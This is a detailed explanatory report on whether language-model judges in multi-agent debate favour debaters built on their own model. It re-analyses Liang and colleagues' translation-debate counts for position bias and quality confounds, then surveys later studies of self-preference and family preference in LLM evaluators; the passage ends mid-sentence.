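# Do LLM judges in multi-agent debate favour debaters built on their own model?

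## What did Liang and colleagues test, and what did they find?

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, reported that when two different language models debated, a language model judge tended to favour the debater built on its own model. They based this on 1,000 short debates about how to translate Chinese sentences into English. In 600 of these, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo debated the company's stronger GPT-4.

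A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a lot of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. The prompt assigns the model's role, so one model can play several roles. A debater is a language model that argues for an answer. The judge is the language model (or, in some other experiments, the person) that reads the debate and picks the winning answer. The judge's choice becomes the whole system's answer, so a judge that favours one debater could pass over a better answer, and nobody using the system's answer would notice.

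Liang and colleagues mainly aimed to fix a fault in how models check their own work. They discuss the judge's preferences in only a few lines of their analysis.

### Why make models debate

In self-reflection, a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. Liang and colleagues argue that this often fails because, once a model has become confident in an answer, further reflection yields no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. They call this Degeneration-of-Thought. To demonstrate it, they had models reflect or debate for five rounds and marked by hand whether each round contradicted the one before. The reflecting models rarely contradicted themselves. Liang and colleagues suspect that biased training data and rigidity contribute to the problem, and add that a model reflecting alone gets little outside feedback.

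An opponent supplies that feedback. Liang and colleagues measured the effect by scoring the difference in wording between a first translation and a later one (100 minus Self-BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share). Self-reflection scored 19.3 and debate 49.7. Some of that increase comes from the design, because the debate score compares the first speaker's translation with one by an opponent told to disagree. The share of translations that went against common sense fell by much less, from 29.0 to 24.8 per cent.

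### How a debate runs

The experiments use two sets of problems on which the obvious answer is usually wrong. The first, Common MT, contains Chinese sentences with an ambiguity that only common sense resolves. The second contains arithmetic puzzles. In one of them, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down it at 3, and the task is to find her average speed. The correct answer is 1.5 metres per second, although simply averaging the two speeds gives 2.

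Each debate opens with a topic, such as how to translate a given sentence correctly. Both debaters are told in a shared prompt that they need not fully agree with each other, since the objective is to find the correct answer. The affirmative side answers first. The negative side is then instructed to disagree, give its reasons and offer its own answer, so its position may not reflect what the model would have answered if asked outside the debate.

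After both have spoken, the judge reads the transcript so far, $H$, and decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution, $J_d(H)$. If it has, the debate stops; otherwise the two sides go another round, up to a maximum of three. If the judge has still not found a correct solution after the last round, it switches to a second mode and extracts a final answer $a$ from the whole transcript, $J_e(H) = a$. All the models run at temperature 0, so they always choose the most probable next word instead of sampling.

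In their example prompt for the judge, Liang and colleagues call the judge a moderator and instruct it to evaluate both sides' answers and decide which is correct. The prompt refers to the debaters only as two sides and does not name the model behind either. If the judge did favour its own model, it was presumably responding to something in the text itself, such as wording, style or a shared way of reasoning.

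Their worked example is the sentence 吃掉敌人一个师. The verb 吃掉 literally means "eat up", but when applied to an enemy division it means "destroy". GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, each working alone, translated the sentence as "Eat up an enemy division", and self-reflection did not correct GPT-3.5-Turbo's mistake. In the debate, the affirmative side made the same literal choice. The negative side proposed "eliminate" because the verb can mean annihilation in a military context. The judge found merit in both and declared no clear preference, so the debate continued. In the second round, the affirmative side objected that "eliminate" loses the sense of devouring, and the negative side replied that soldiers use the verb to mean complete destruction, not consumption. The judge then found the negative side more convincing and chose "Eliminate an enemy division".

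Most debates were shorter than this one and ended after a single round. When Liang and colleagues prevented the judge from ending debates early, the translations got worse. When they told the debaters to disagree on every point, the debaters did so almost without exception, and the translations were worse than with the milder default prompt. Adding debaters also lowered the human rating of the translations, from 3.69 on a five-point scale with two debaters to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four.

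In 2023, debate looked like a good way to get better answers from a cheap model. On the part of Common MT that tests ambiguous words, professional translators rated Turbo at 3.14 alone and 3.78 with debate, compared with 3.41 for GPT-4 alone. On the arithmetic puzzles, debate raised Turbo from 26 to 37 per cent correct, though GPT-4 alone reached 51. Later tests have been less favourable. In *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran five debate frameworks on nine benchmarks and found that they did not consistently beat simpler single-model methods, even with more computation. Their review of the field includes the design with an affirmative side, a negative side and a judge, which they call Multi-Persona. Their result concerns whether debate improves answers, so it doesn't show whether judges favour particular debaters.

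### Whom the judges chose

To study the judge, Liang and colleagues varied which model played each role and counted how often the judge adopted each side's answer as the final one. The first version of the paper, from May 2023, includes five of these role assignments, with 200 debates for each.

| Judge | Affirmative side | Negative side | Affirmative wins | Negative wins | Ties | In the October 2024 version? |
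|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | Turbo | Turbo | 87 | 104 | 9 | Yes |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 67 | 124 | 9 | Yes |
| Turbo | Turbo | GPT-4 | 78 | 114 | 8 | No |
| GPT-4 | Turbo | GPT-4 | 52 | 136 | 12 | Yes |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Turbo | 120 | 77 | 3 | Yes |

The 200 debates must be on the 200 Common MT items that test ambiguous words, the "lexical" part, which includes the sentence about the enemy division. The arithmetic set held only 50 questions in May 2023, too few for 200 debates. Liang and colleagues had enlarged it to 200 by the later version, so a reader who starts there could easily mistake the source of the counts. On the lexical items, one translation is usually right and the other is wrongly literal, so the judge was seldom choosing between two equally good answers.

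Two of the settings are self-play debates, in which both debaters are copies of one model. The judge also runs on that model, so a preference for its own model cannot explain why one side wins more often. The negative side won more often in both settings, by 104 to 87 with Turbo in every role and by 124 to 67 with GPT-4. Liang and colleagues write that the judge "consistently favors the negative side". The GPT-4 result supports this well, but the Turbo result is weaker evidence, since a fair coin tossed 191 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

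Liang and colleagues take the judge's lean towards the negative side as a good sign. On their account, the affirmative side tends to give the intuitive wrong answer to hard problems, the negative side corrects it, and the judge rightly sides with the correction. But the negative side also speaks last in every round, so the lean could also come from position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where or when it appears. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) reports this bias in the two model lines at issue. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both tended to name the side that closed the debate as the winner, and both favoured whichever candidate response came second in the prompt. Because Liang and colleagues kept the speaking order fixed, their counts cannot show whether the negative side won because it was right or because it spoke last, though probably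 both played a part.

The claim about favouritism rests on the debates between different models. With GPT-4 as judge, the GPT-4 debater won 136 debates to 52 when it spoke second. When the models swapped sides, it still won by 120 to 77, despite the usual tendency to favour the negative side, which speaks second.

In the only mixed setting with a Turbo judge, Turbo spoke first and GPT-4 second, and GPT-4 won 114 to 78. The judge therefore picked its own model less often, but these totals also reflect which debater translated better and which spoke last. Liang and colleagues did not report results for the reverse speaking order.

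This lone Turbo-judged row is missing from the last of the paper's four versions, which are dated May 2023 and June, July and October 2024. The last version, labelled EMNLP 2024 after a large conference on natural language processing, keeps both self-play rows and both mixed rows with a GPT-4 judge. The authors give no reason for the omission, which may have a mundane explanation, such as wanting a tidier table. But it leaves GPT-4 as the only judge of mixed debates in the published paper, and GPT-4 is also the stronger of the two debaters.

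### What the authors claim

In their list of contributions, Liang and colleagues state without hedging that the judge leans towards whichever debater shares its "backbone", the model that a debater or judge runs on. They are more cautious in the conclusion they draw from this, writing that LLMs "might not be a fair judge" when the agents run on different models. For this phrase they cite *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), which first circulated in 2023. The hedge is still in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, published in the conference proceedings in November 2024.

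Liang and colleagues describe an own-model preference, in which a judge gives text from the model it runs on more support than the text's quality earns. A family preference is the same extra support for text from other models of the same developer and line. People who cite the experiment as evidence that judges favour their own family are claiming more than it shows. Turbo and GPT-4 both come from OpenAI's GPT line, so a preference for that whole line would have helped both debaters in every one of the 600 mixed debates and left little or no trace in the counts. Finding a family preference would require at least one debater from another developer, and none of the five settings has one.

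Two arrangements would prevent a judge from favouring debaters built on its own model. The judge and all the debaters could run on the same model, so that no debater has an advantage, or the judge could run on a model that none of the debaters use. With the second arrangement, the judge might still favour debaters built on models from its own family.

### How much the choice of judge matters

A separate experiment in the same paper is relevant to how much a poor judge can harm the final translation. Liang and colleagues tested Turbo and Vicuna-13b, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, as judges of debates between two copies of Turbo and between two copies of Vicuna. They scored the final translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, and with human ratings. For the human score, they averaged the ratings of three professional translators, who rated each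 sentence from 1 to 5. The translators saw the output of all the methods in shuffled order, without knowing which method produced each sentence.

| Debaters | Judge | COMET | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | Vicuna-13b | 79.9 | 3.20 |
| Vicuna-13b | Turbo | 80.4 | 3.25 |
| Turbo | Vicuna-13b | 83.2 | 3.47 |
| Turbo | Turbo | 84.4 | 3.69 |

Strong debaters under a weak judge did better than weak debaters under a strong judge, scoring 83.2 against 80.4 on COMET and 3.47 against 3.25 in the translators' ratings. Liang and colleagues conclude that the debaters limit how good the translation can be and that the choice of judge is secondary. This makes sense because a judge can do little with two bad translations.

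On COMET, the debaters clearly mattered more than the judge. Better debaters added 3.3 or 4.0 points, depending on the judge, while a better judge added 0.5 or 1.2. The gap was smaller in the human scores. When Turbo debated, replacing a Vicuna judge with a Turbo judge added 0.22 points, close to the 0.27 that better debaters added under a Vicuna judge. So the judge seems to matter more when the debaters are good, perhaps because good debaters more often give a right answer that a weak judge can miss.

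However, all of these debates were self-play, so the judge never had to choose between its own model and a different one. The experiment therefore measures how competent a judge is, but not whether it favours its own model. It also does not test debates in which one debater is much better than the other, where backing the wrong side would be a more serious mistake.

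## Do the counts show favouritism, or a better debater winning?

Liang and colleagues report the judge's choices only as raw counts. The percentages, significance tests and worked scenarios below are this report's own calculations from those counts.

The GPT-4 judge evaluated 400 mixed debates, and GPT-4 spoke second in half of them. The judge chose GPT-4 in 256 debates (64 per cent) and Turbo in 129, and called 15 ties. Because the speaking order was balanced, any preference for the second speaker should roughly cancel out, and it can't account for GPT-4's two-to-one lead.

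However, the judge may pick its own model's text because that text is better, which is the quality confound. GPT-4 was the better translator in a human check in the first version of the paper, with 68.5 per cent of its solo translations correct, against 62.5 per cent of Turbo's. Even an unbiased judge would therefore choose GPT-4 more often, so a lopsided count is not enough to show bias.

The confound can be large. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models judge their own answers against those of seven other models, on maths, factual and coding problems with a known right answer. More accurate models preferred their own answers more often, so a simple count of votes would have made the most accurate models look the most biased, even though most of those votes were correct. On maths problems where exactly one of the two answers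 was right, when the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answer, that choice was correct about 97 and 95 per cent of the time, respectively.

### Separating position from identity

When GPT-4 judges debates between two copies of itself, any difference between the sides comes from their roles and speaking order, so these debates are the baseline. Replacing one debater with Turbo shows how far the result moves from that baseline. The shares below exclude ties.

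| Affirmative side | Negative side | Negative side's share of wins | Change from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 64.9% | |
| Turbo | GPT-4 | 72.3% | +7.4 points |
| GPT-4 | Turbo | 39.1% | −25.8 points |

The rise of 7.4 points is within sampling error: if the swap had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The fall of 25.8 points is far outside it, with odds of less than one in a million. (These tests treat the rows as separate samples. All three presumably use the same 200 sentences, so a sentence-by-sentence comparison would be more sensitive, but the totals don't allow one.)

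Both changes favour GPT-4, as would be expected if the judge prefers its own model or if GPT-4 is the better debater. The changes differ in size, which perhaps slightly supports the second explanation. A fixed bonus for GPT-4's text should matter about as much whichever seat Turbo took. If the judge was responding to quality, the negative seat might matter more, because the debater there has to find the reading that the first speaker missed. This is weak evidence, however, because the difference between the two changes is close to what chance could produce.

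### Holding the debaters fixed

A better test keeps the pair of debaters the same and changes only the judge. In this same-debater comparison, the measure of own-model preference for a candidate $c$ is

$$D_c = S(c,c) - \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq c} S(k,c),$$

where $S(k,c)$ is the support that judge $k$ gives candidate $c$, and $J$ is the number of judges. In words, it is the support from the candidate's own-model judge minus the average support from the other judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, apply the same idea to ranked answers to medical questions, and Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, set out the version for pairwise verdicts. As Ansari and colleagues explain, every judge assesses the same answer, so its quality cancels out. They contrast this with the rate at which a judge ranks its own model's answer above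 a competitor's, which mixes quality with bias. The 64 per cent above is a figure of that second kind.

The comparison depends on the row that Liang and colleagues left out of the later version. In both rows below, Turbo speaks first and GPT-4 second. Ties count as half a win for each side.

| Judge | Support for GPT-4 | Support for Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% | 29% |
| Turbo | 59% | 41% |

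The GPT-4 judge gave the GPT-4 debater 12 points more than the Turbo judge did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 3 to 21 points.

Comparing the candidates under one judge gives a very different picture. The GPT-4 judge gave its own model 42 points more than Turbo, which looks like heavy bias. The Turbo judge gave its own model 18 points less than GPT-4, which looks like bias against itself. Suppose instead that GPT-4 earns $b$ points above 50 from any judge, through better answers or the advantage of speaking second, and that each judge adds $g$ points for its own model:

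$$50 + b + g = 71, \qquad 50 + b - g = 59.$$

This gives $b = 15$ and $g = 6$. The one-judge comparisons are $2(g + b) = 42$ and $2(g - b) = -18$, so GPT-4's general advantage, $b$, inflates the first and hides any preference in the second. In the same-debater comparison, $b$ cancels, leaving $2g = 12$.

The omitted row, compared with the matching GPT-4 row, is the paper's best evidence of favouritism, even though the Turbo judge preferred GPT-4 to its own model. But the comparison cannot show which judge is responsible. With two judges and two debaters, Turbo loses every point GPT-4 gains, so the difference for Turbo is also 12 (41 minus 29). The GPT-4 judge might favour GPT-4, the Turbo judge might favour Turbo, or both.

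The judges may also differ in how strongly they lean towards the second speaker. In self-play, the GPT-4 judge gave the negative side 64 per cent support, and the Turbo judge gave it 54 per cent. The debaters also differed, so the judges may not be the cause of this gap. But GPT-4 spoke second in both rows of the table, so a stronger lean towards the second speaker would raise the GPT-4 judge's support for GPT-4 regardless of which model wrote the text.

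The GPT-4 judge's results in both orders give some idea of how much speaking order could matter. It gave GPT-4 71 per cent support when GPT-4 spoke second and 61 per cent when it spoke first, an average of 66. If the Turbo judge had no lean towards the second speaker, its support for GPT-4 would be 59 per cent in either order, and the gap between the judges would shrink to about 7 points, which chance would produce roughly one time in ten. If it leaned as much as the GPT-4 judge, the gap would stay at 12 points.

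### Could GPT-4 simply be the sharper judge?

Using the same debaters for every judge controls for the debaters' quality, but not for how well each judge can tell which answer is better. If GPT-4 usually has the better answer, a good judge will choose GPT-4 more often than a poor judge will, even if neither judge favours it.

Let $q$ be the share of disputes in which GPT-4 has the better answer, and $a$ the share in which the judge picks the better answer, whoever gave it. GPT-4's support is then

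$$S = qa + (1-q)(1-a).$$

The first term covers GPT-4's deserved wins and the second its undeserved ones. If $q$ is 75 per cent, a judge who is right 92 per cent of the time gives GPT-4 71 per cent support, and one who is right 68 per cent of the time gives it 59 per cent. If $q$ is 90 per cent, the judges need to be right only about 76 and 61 per cent of the time to give the same support. The explanation fails only if $q$ is below 71 per cent, because then even a perfect judge would give GPT-4 too little support.

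GPT-4 is probably the more accurate judge. Chen and colleagues found that models that solved more problems also judged answers more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 on maths, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 on code.

Judging errors can also be mistaken for self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost to that rival. If the judge is just as likely to vote for the substitute, its original vote was probably an error. Across their reproductions of four earlier experiments, such errors accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference.

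They tested the two models used in Liang and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. When judging news summaries, both models backed their own worse summaries about half the time, but they backed other models' worse summaries at rates 18 to 23 points higher. On German–English translation, however, three smaller models backed their own worse translations 3 to 8 points more often than other models' worse translations, a small but statistically significant difference. Judging error is therefore a serious rival explanation, but it does not account for own-model preference in every case.

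The solo accuracies count against this explanation in Liang and colleagues' experiment. Suppose each debater gave the translation it would have given alone, and a perfect judge chose the correct one whenever only one was correct and split the remaining debates evenly. GPT-4's expected support would be

$$50 + \frac{68.5 - 62.5}{2} = 53 \text{ per cent},$$

however much the two models' mistakes overlapped. A judge who tossed a coin would give it 50 per cent. On these figures, then, going from a useless judge to a perfect one adds only 3 points, far short of the 12 observed.

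But some results fit neither the solo accuracies nor own-model preference. The Turbo judge gave GPT-4, the other model, 59 per cent support, which is more than the perfect judge would give. In GPT-4's self-play debates, both sides had the same solo accuracy, yet the negative side received 64 per cent.

The mismatch has two plausible explanations. The negative side is told to disagree with an answer already given, which may lead a capable model to the right reading more often than its solo score suggests. In the same human check, debate raised Turbo's accuracy to 79.5 per cent, from 62.5 per cent alone. Scoring translations only as right or wrong also ignores differences between two correct ones, and a judge may reasonably prefer the one that reads better.

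But debate doesn't always improve on a solo answer. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Machine Translation*, Shen, Naradowsky and colleagues (2026) adapted the same for-and-against format to translation between English and Japanese, using GPT-4.1. One agent defended an initial translation, another had to propose an alternative, and a moderator chose between them or combined them. For translation into Japanese, the share of translations that improved minus the share that got worse was close to zero in each of three rounds: −0.4, −1.4 and +1.5 per cent. The sentences came from a general translation test, not one designed to cause mistakes, so there was probably less for an opponent to correct.

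The sharper-judge explanation therefore depends on how often GPT-4 had the better answer in the debates, which Liang and colleagues did not report. GPT-4's lead when answering alone is too small to support the explanation.

### What the experiment would have needed

A correctness check on each verdict would be the most useful addition. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes such a check for ordinary LLM judging, comparing the score a judge gives its own response with a "gold" judgment that stands in for the response's true quality. In the debates, translators could have marked which side had the better translation without knowing which model wrote each one.

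The debates that GPT-4 deserved to lose would then distinguish between the two explanations. In the scenario where the GPT-4 judge is right 92 per cent of the time and the Turbo judge 68 per cent, the GPT-4 judge wrongly backs GPT-4 in 8 per cent of these debates and the Turbo judge in 32 per cent. If the GPT-4 judge instead backed GPT-4 in more of these debates than the Turbo judge did, its greater skill could not explain the difference.

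Another 200 debates with a Turbo judge and the sides swapped would have dealt with the uncertainty about speaking order. The two judges should also have read identical transcripts. The first round should be nearly the same under both, since the debaters run at temperature 0 and the judge has not yet intervened. But the judge decides when to stop, so one might end a debate after that round while the other lets it continue and reads new arguments. Recording each debate once, at a fixed length, would have given both judges the same transcript.

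A judge from a second developer could have shown whether GPT-4 or Turbo departed further from an outsider's verdicts, and a debater from that developer would have allowed a test of family preference, which these counts cannot provide. The 12-point gap is in the direction that own-model preference predicts and is probably not due to chance, but a GPT-4 judge that was better at picking the stronger debater, or that leaned more towards the second speaker, could also have produced it.

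## Has the preference appeared in other debates and with other judges?

Liang and colleagues used two judges from the same developer, and the judges may have read different transcripts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, avoided both problems, although they were studying a different question, whether a judge can find the right answer by reading a debate between two better-informed models.

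### Three judges on the same debates

Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters built on four models: GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, and Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3 from Anthropic. Debaters built on the same model differed in how they chose or revised their arguments. In each debate, two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge saw three rounds of argument but not the story, and a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story.

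Each of the 40 matches covered 291 questions, and each debater argued both answers to every question, so neither always had the easier side. GPT-4-Turbo judged the tournament as it ran. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged the same transcripts. To offset position bias, each judge read every debate twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time.

Changing the judge changed some debaters' rankings, but Khan and colleagues saw "no clear sign" that judges ranked debaters built on their own base model higher. They give no overall figure, so the table uses their match results to average the win rates for each pairing of models.

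| Matches | Claude 2.1 judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo judge | GPT-4-Turbo judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo's wins over Claude 2.1 (6 matches) | 55.2% | 52.2% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's wins over GPT-3.5-Turbo (2 matches) | 75.2% | 70.3% | 82.4% |
| Claude 2.1 or 1.3's wins over GPT-3.5-Turbo (6 matches) | 59.9% | 55.9% | 66.6% |

GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 2.1 slightly less often under the GPT-4-Turbo judge (52.7 per cent) than under the Claude judge (55.2 per cent), which is the opposite of what we would expect if judges favoured their own model. The same was true in five of the six matches. The Claude judge also ranked GPT-4-Turbo debaters in all of the top five places, while the GPT-4-Turbo judge put a Claude debater fourth.

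For most debaters on either side, GPT-4-Turbo also chose the most persuasive of several drafts or the most useful of several criticisms. This selection may have made Claude's arguments more persuasive to the GPT-4-Turbo judge as well, which could hide any preference that judge had for its own model. Khan and colleagues suspect this effect because Claude debaters that relied on the selection of drafts tended to rank lower under the other two judges. In the only match between the two models without any selection, GPT-4-Turbo won 60.7 per cent of the time under the Claude judge and 58.2 per cent under its own. This is again the opposite of own-model preference, but one match is too small a sample to rule out chance.

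The second row of the table repeats Liang and colleagues' pairing with a later version of GPT-4. The two OpenAI judges differ by 12 points, as they did in the translation debates, and the Claude judge falls between them. This pattern is consistent with each OpenAI judge favouring its own model, but the two also differed by 11 points when Claude debaters faced GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the GPT-4-Turbo judge had no debater on its own model. In those debates, the GPT-4-Turbo judge favoured the Claude debaters more than any other judge did, including the Claude judge.

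The GPT-3.5-Turbo judge might still have favoured its own model. In all eight matches between GPT-3.5-Turbo and another model, it gave GPT-3.5-Turbo more wins than the other judges did. On average, GPT-3.5-Turbo won 40.5 per cent of the time under the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge, 36.3 per cent under Claude and 29.5 per cent under GPT-4-Turbo. However, this judge's results were also closer than the other judges' when both debaters ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and own-model preference could not matter. In the most one-sided of these matches, the stronger debater won 64 per cent of the time under the GPT-3.5-Turbo judge, 73 per cent under Claude and 77 per cent under GPT-4-Turbo.

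Frequent judging errors would bring win rates closer to 50 per cent, whether the debaters used the same model or different ones. Position bias has a similar effect, because a judge that picks the same position in both readings of a debate gives each side one win, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias of the judges. In the six matches between two GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters, win rates were on average 7.2 points from 50 per cent when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged, compared with 11.1 for Claude and 12.2 for GPT-4-Turbo. If win rates in the eight matches against other models were closer to 50 per cent by the same proportion, GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge would give its own model a win rate of 41 per cent (with Claude as the reference) or 38 per cent (with GPT-4-Turbo). The actual rate was 40.5 per cent, close enough to these estimates that there may be no own-model preference.

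A more recent paper, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (Cao and Zhao, 2025), used a wider range of models. It turned exam questions into debates in which one model defended the official answer and another argued for an alternative, without telling the judge which was official. In the main tournament, GPT-4o judged eleven models from five developers, including itself, and every pair debated 50 questions twice, swapping roles. GPT-4o came fifth as a debater, with 581 wins out of 1,000, although it had come third when the models answered the same questions alone. Because the tournament had only one judge, it is impossible to tell whether GPT-4o won some of those debates by favouring itself.

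Cao and Zhao also tried seven judges on debates among four models from OpenAI and Mistral, and six of the judges gave the same ranking. This is reassuring about large differences between debaters, but a ranking can miss a small preference for a judge's own model. In the main tournament, stronger models typically won 70 to 90 per cent of their debates against weaker ones, so a bonus of a few percentage points would not reverse the result.

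### Judging without debate

The evidence for favouritism is stronger when a judge compares or grades finished answers. Awuni and colleagues tested four open-weight model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). A judge from each family compared answers from all six pairings of the families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own text, so the experiment measures preference for a judge's own family rather than its own model.

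| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Every family did better under its own judge, by an average of 6.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4, calculated from unrounded figures). Judging errors could explain some of this pattern. An error-prone Yi judge, for instance, would pull Yi's support up towards 50 per cent without favouring Yi. But errors alone could not lift Gemma's support past 50 per cent, from 45.9 to 54.3.

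Better answers do not seem to explain the result either. Two researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. When Awuni and colleagues added these human verdicts to their statistical model, the family preference was as strong as before. The two researchers disagreed often enough, though, that they could have missed small differences in quality.

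Reversing the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4 per cent of cases, ranging from 42.1 per cent for the Qwen judge to 78.8 per cent for the Gemma judge. Random error alone cannot produce a rate above 50 per cent, because a judge that independently picks a given answer with probability $p$ each time will give two different verdicts with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.5. The Gemma judge must therefore often have chosen by position, and the judges as a group tended to choose the answer shown first.

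Awuni and colleagues counted each reversal as a tie, which cancels position bias but also discards any family preference in those pairs. In the pairs where the verdict held, the family lift was 21.1 points, but that is not a better estimate because steadier judges such as Qwen contributed more of those pairs. The 6.7-point average falls to 3.7 without the Qwen judge.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, included GPT and Claude models and controlled for quality with human scores throughout. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded one another's answers, and three trained annotators graded every answer on the same scales. In simplified form, they modelled a judge's score as

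$$\text{score} = a + b\,h + \gamma\,[\text{own model}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}].$$

Here $h$ is the human score, $a$ is the judge's general leniency and $b$ is how closely the judge follows the humans. $\gamma$ is the bonus for the judge's own answers, and $\lambda$ is the bonus for answers from other models in its family. Each bracket equals 1 when its label applies and 0 otherwise, and a judge's own answers do not count towards the family term.

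Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores warranted. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The own-model effects were small, around 0.02 when most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but similar to the differences between the best models. The results held when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from judges in other families.

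*PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in seven languages. It measured how much more a judge supported a related model than the human labels did, then subtracted the same excess for six control judges. The difference was positive for most pairs of judge and related model.

Two experiments with newer models compare judges on identical text but do not use human verdicts to measure the preference. In the medical test by Ansari and colleagues, eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from doctors, and each ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average gap was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, when the judges ranked simulated consultations of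 two to eight turns, which look more like a debate transcript.

In the medical test, judges also ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not isolate family preference. But each family has only two models, so if each ranking counts equally, judges who favoured only their own answers would have produced a family figure of about 0.6. On that assumption, a figure of 1.27 means judges also ranked the other family member's answers more than a place higher. The doctors' review of the answers is unfinished, so some of these favourable rankings may turn out to be deserved.

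In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared four judges on the same customer-complaint conversations. Relative to the other three judges, each judge gave its largest bonus to its own model. The bonus was 0.27 standard deviations of the judge's scores for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 judge gave no significant bonus to GPT-4o and marked GPT-4o mini down by 0.12, so its preference did not extend to these two related models. Ng and colleagues checked the judges' general reliability against human ratings, but did not use those ratings to test whether the bonuses were deserved.

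GPT-5 had the weakest preference for its own model of those four judges, while the GPT-5.6 models had the strongest in the medical test. A judge's developer is therefore a poor predictor of how biased the judge will be on a given task.

Other recent tests found little or no preference:

- *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score the same 200 outputs. The largest advantage for a judge's own family was 1.2 per cent, which was not statistically significant.
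- *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) used judges from the same three developers to label sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who is wrong. The judges' departures from one another on their own families were small and went in different directions.
- *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong sign that judges passed more of their own family's responses on child safety.

These judges were mostly checking for a specific fault, which may leave less room for taste than a debate judge's usual task of deciding which of two answers is better overall. The 200-output test could also have missed a preference of a few points.

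Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own output, nine disfavoured it and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured its own output most strongly. Own-model preference is therefore common, but a new judge could either favour or disfavour its own model.

### How can a judge favour a debater it cannot identify?

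Hiding the debaters' names, as Liang and colleagues did, does little to prevent a preference. When Ansari and colleagues labelled each medical answer with the model that wrote it, judges' preference for their own model's answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Most of the effect must come from the judge's response to the text itself.

Familiarity may explain the preference. A language model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it, and it gives higher probabilities to text like its own. Awuni and colleagues measured this on the first 400 characters of each answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 50 per cent and 25 per cent.

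Judges also tended to choose the answer they found more predictable. Belonging to the judge's model family raised a debater's odds of support by about 35 per cent before the statistical model accounted for predictability, and by about 12 per cent afterwards (the coefficient fell by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116). A broader measure of similarity in meaning and style did not predict the judges' choices.

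This is only a correlation. Judges may prefer text because it is familiar, but models in one family may also have similar criteria for a good answer. Their answers would then be both easier for the judge to predict and better by its criteria. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

Judges may also favour their own writing because they recognise it. According to Ansari and colleagues, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed in 2024 that models could recognise and favour their own text on tasks such as summarising news. Spiliopoulou and colleagues object that the 2024 work did not rule out differences in text quality as the explanation. The link it found between recognition and preference is also only an association, and familiarity could produce both. Recognition is a poor explanation for a judge's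 preference for other models in its family, because the judge did not write their text, although it might mistake a closely related model's writing for its own.

A third explanation is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark answers to exam questions as right or wrong without an answer key. They separately measured how alike each judge and answering model were on multiple-choice versions of the questions:

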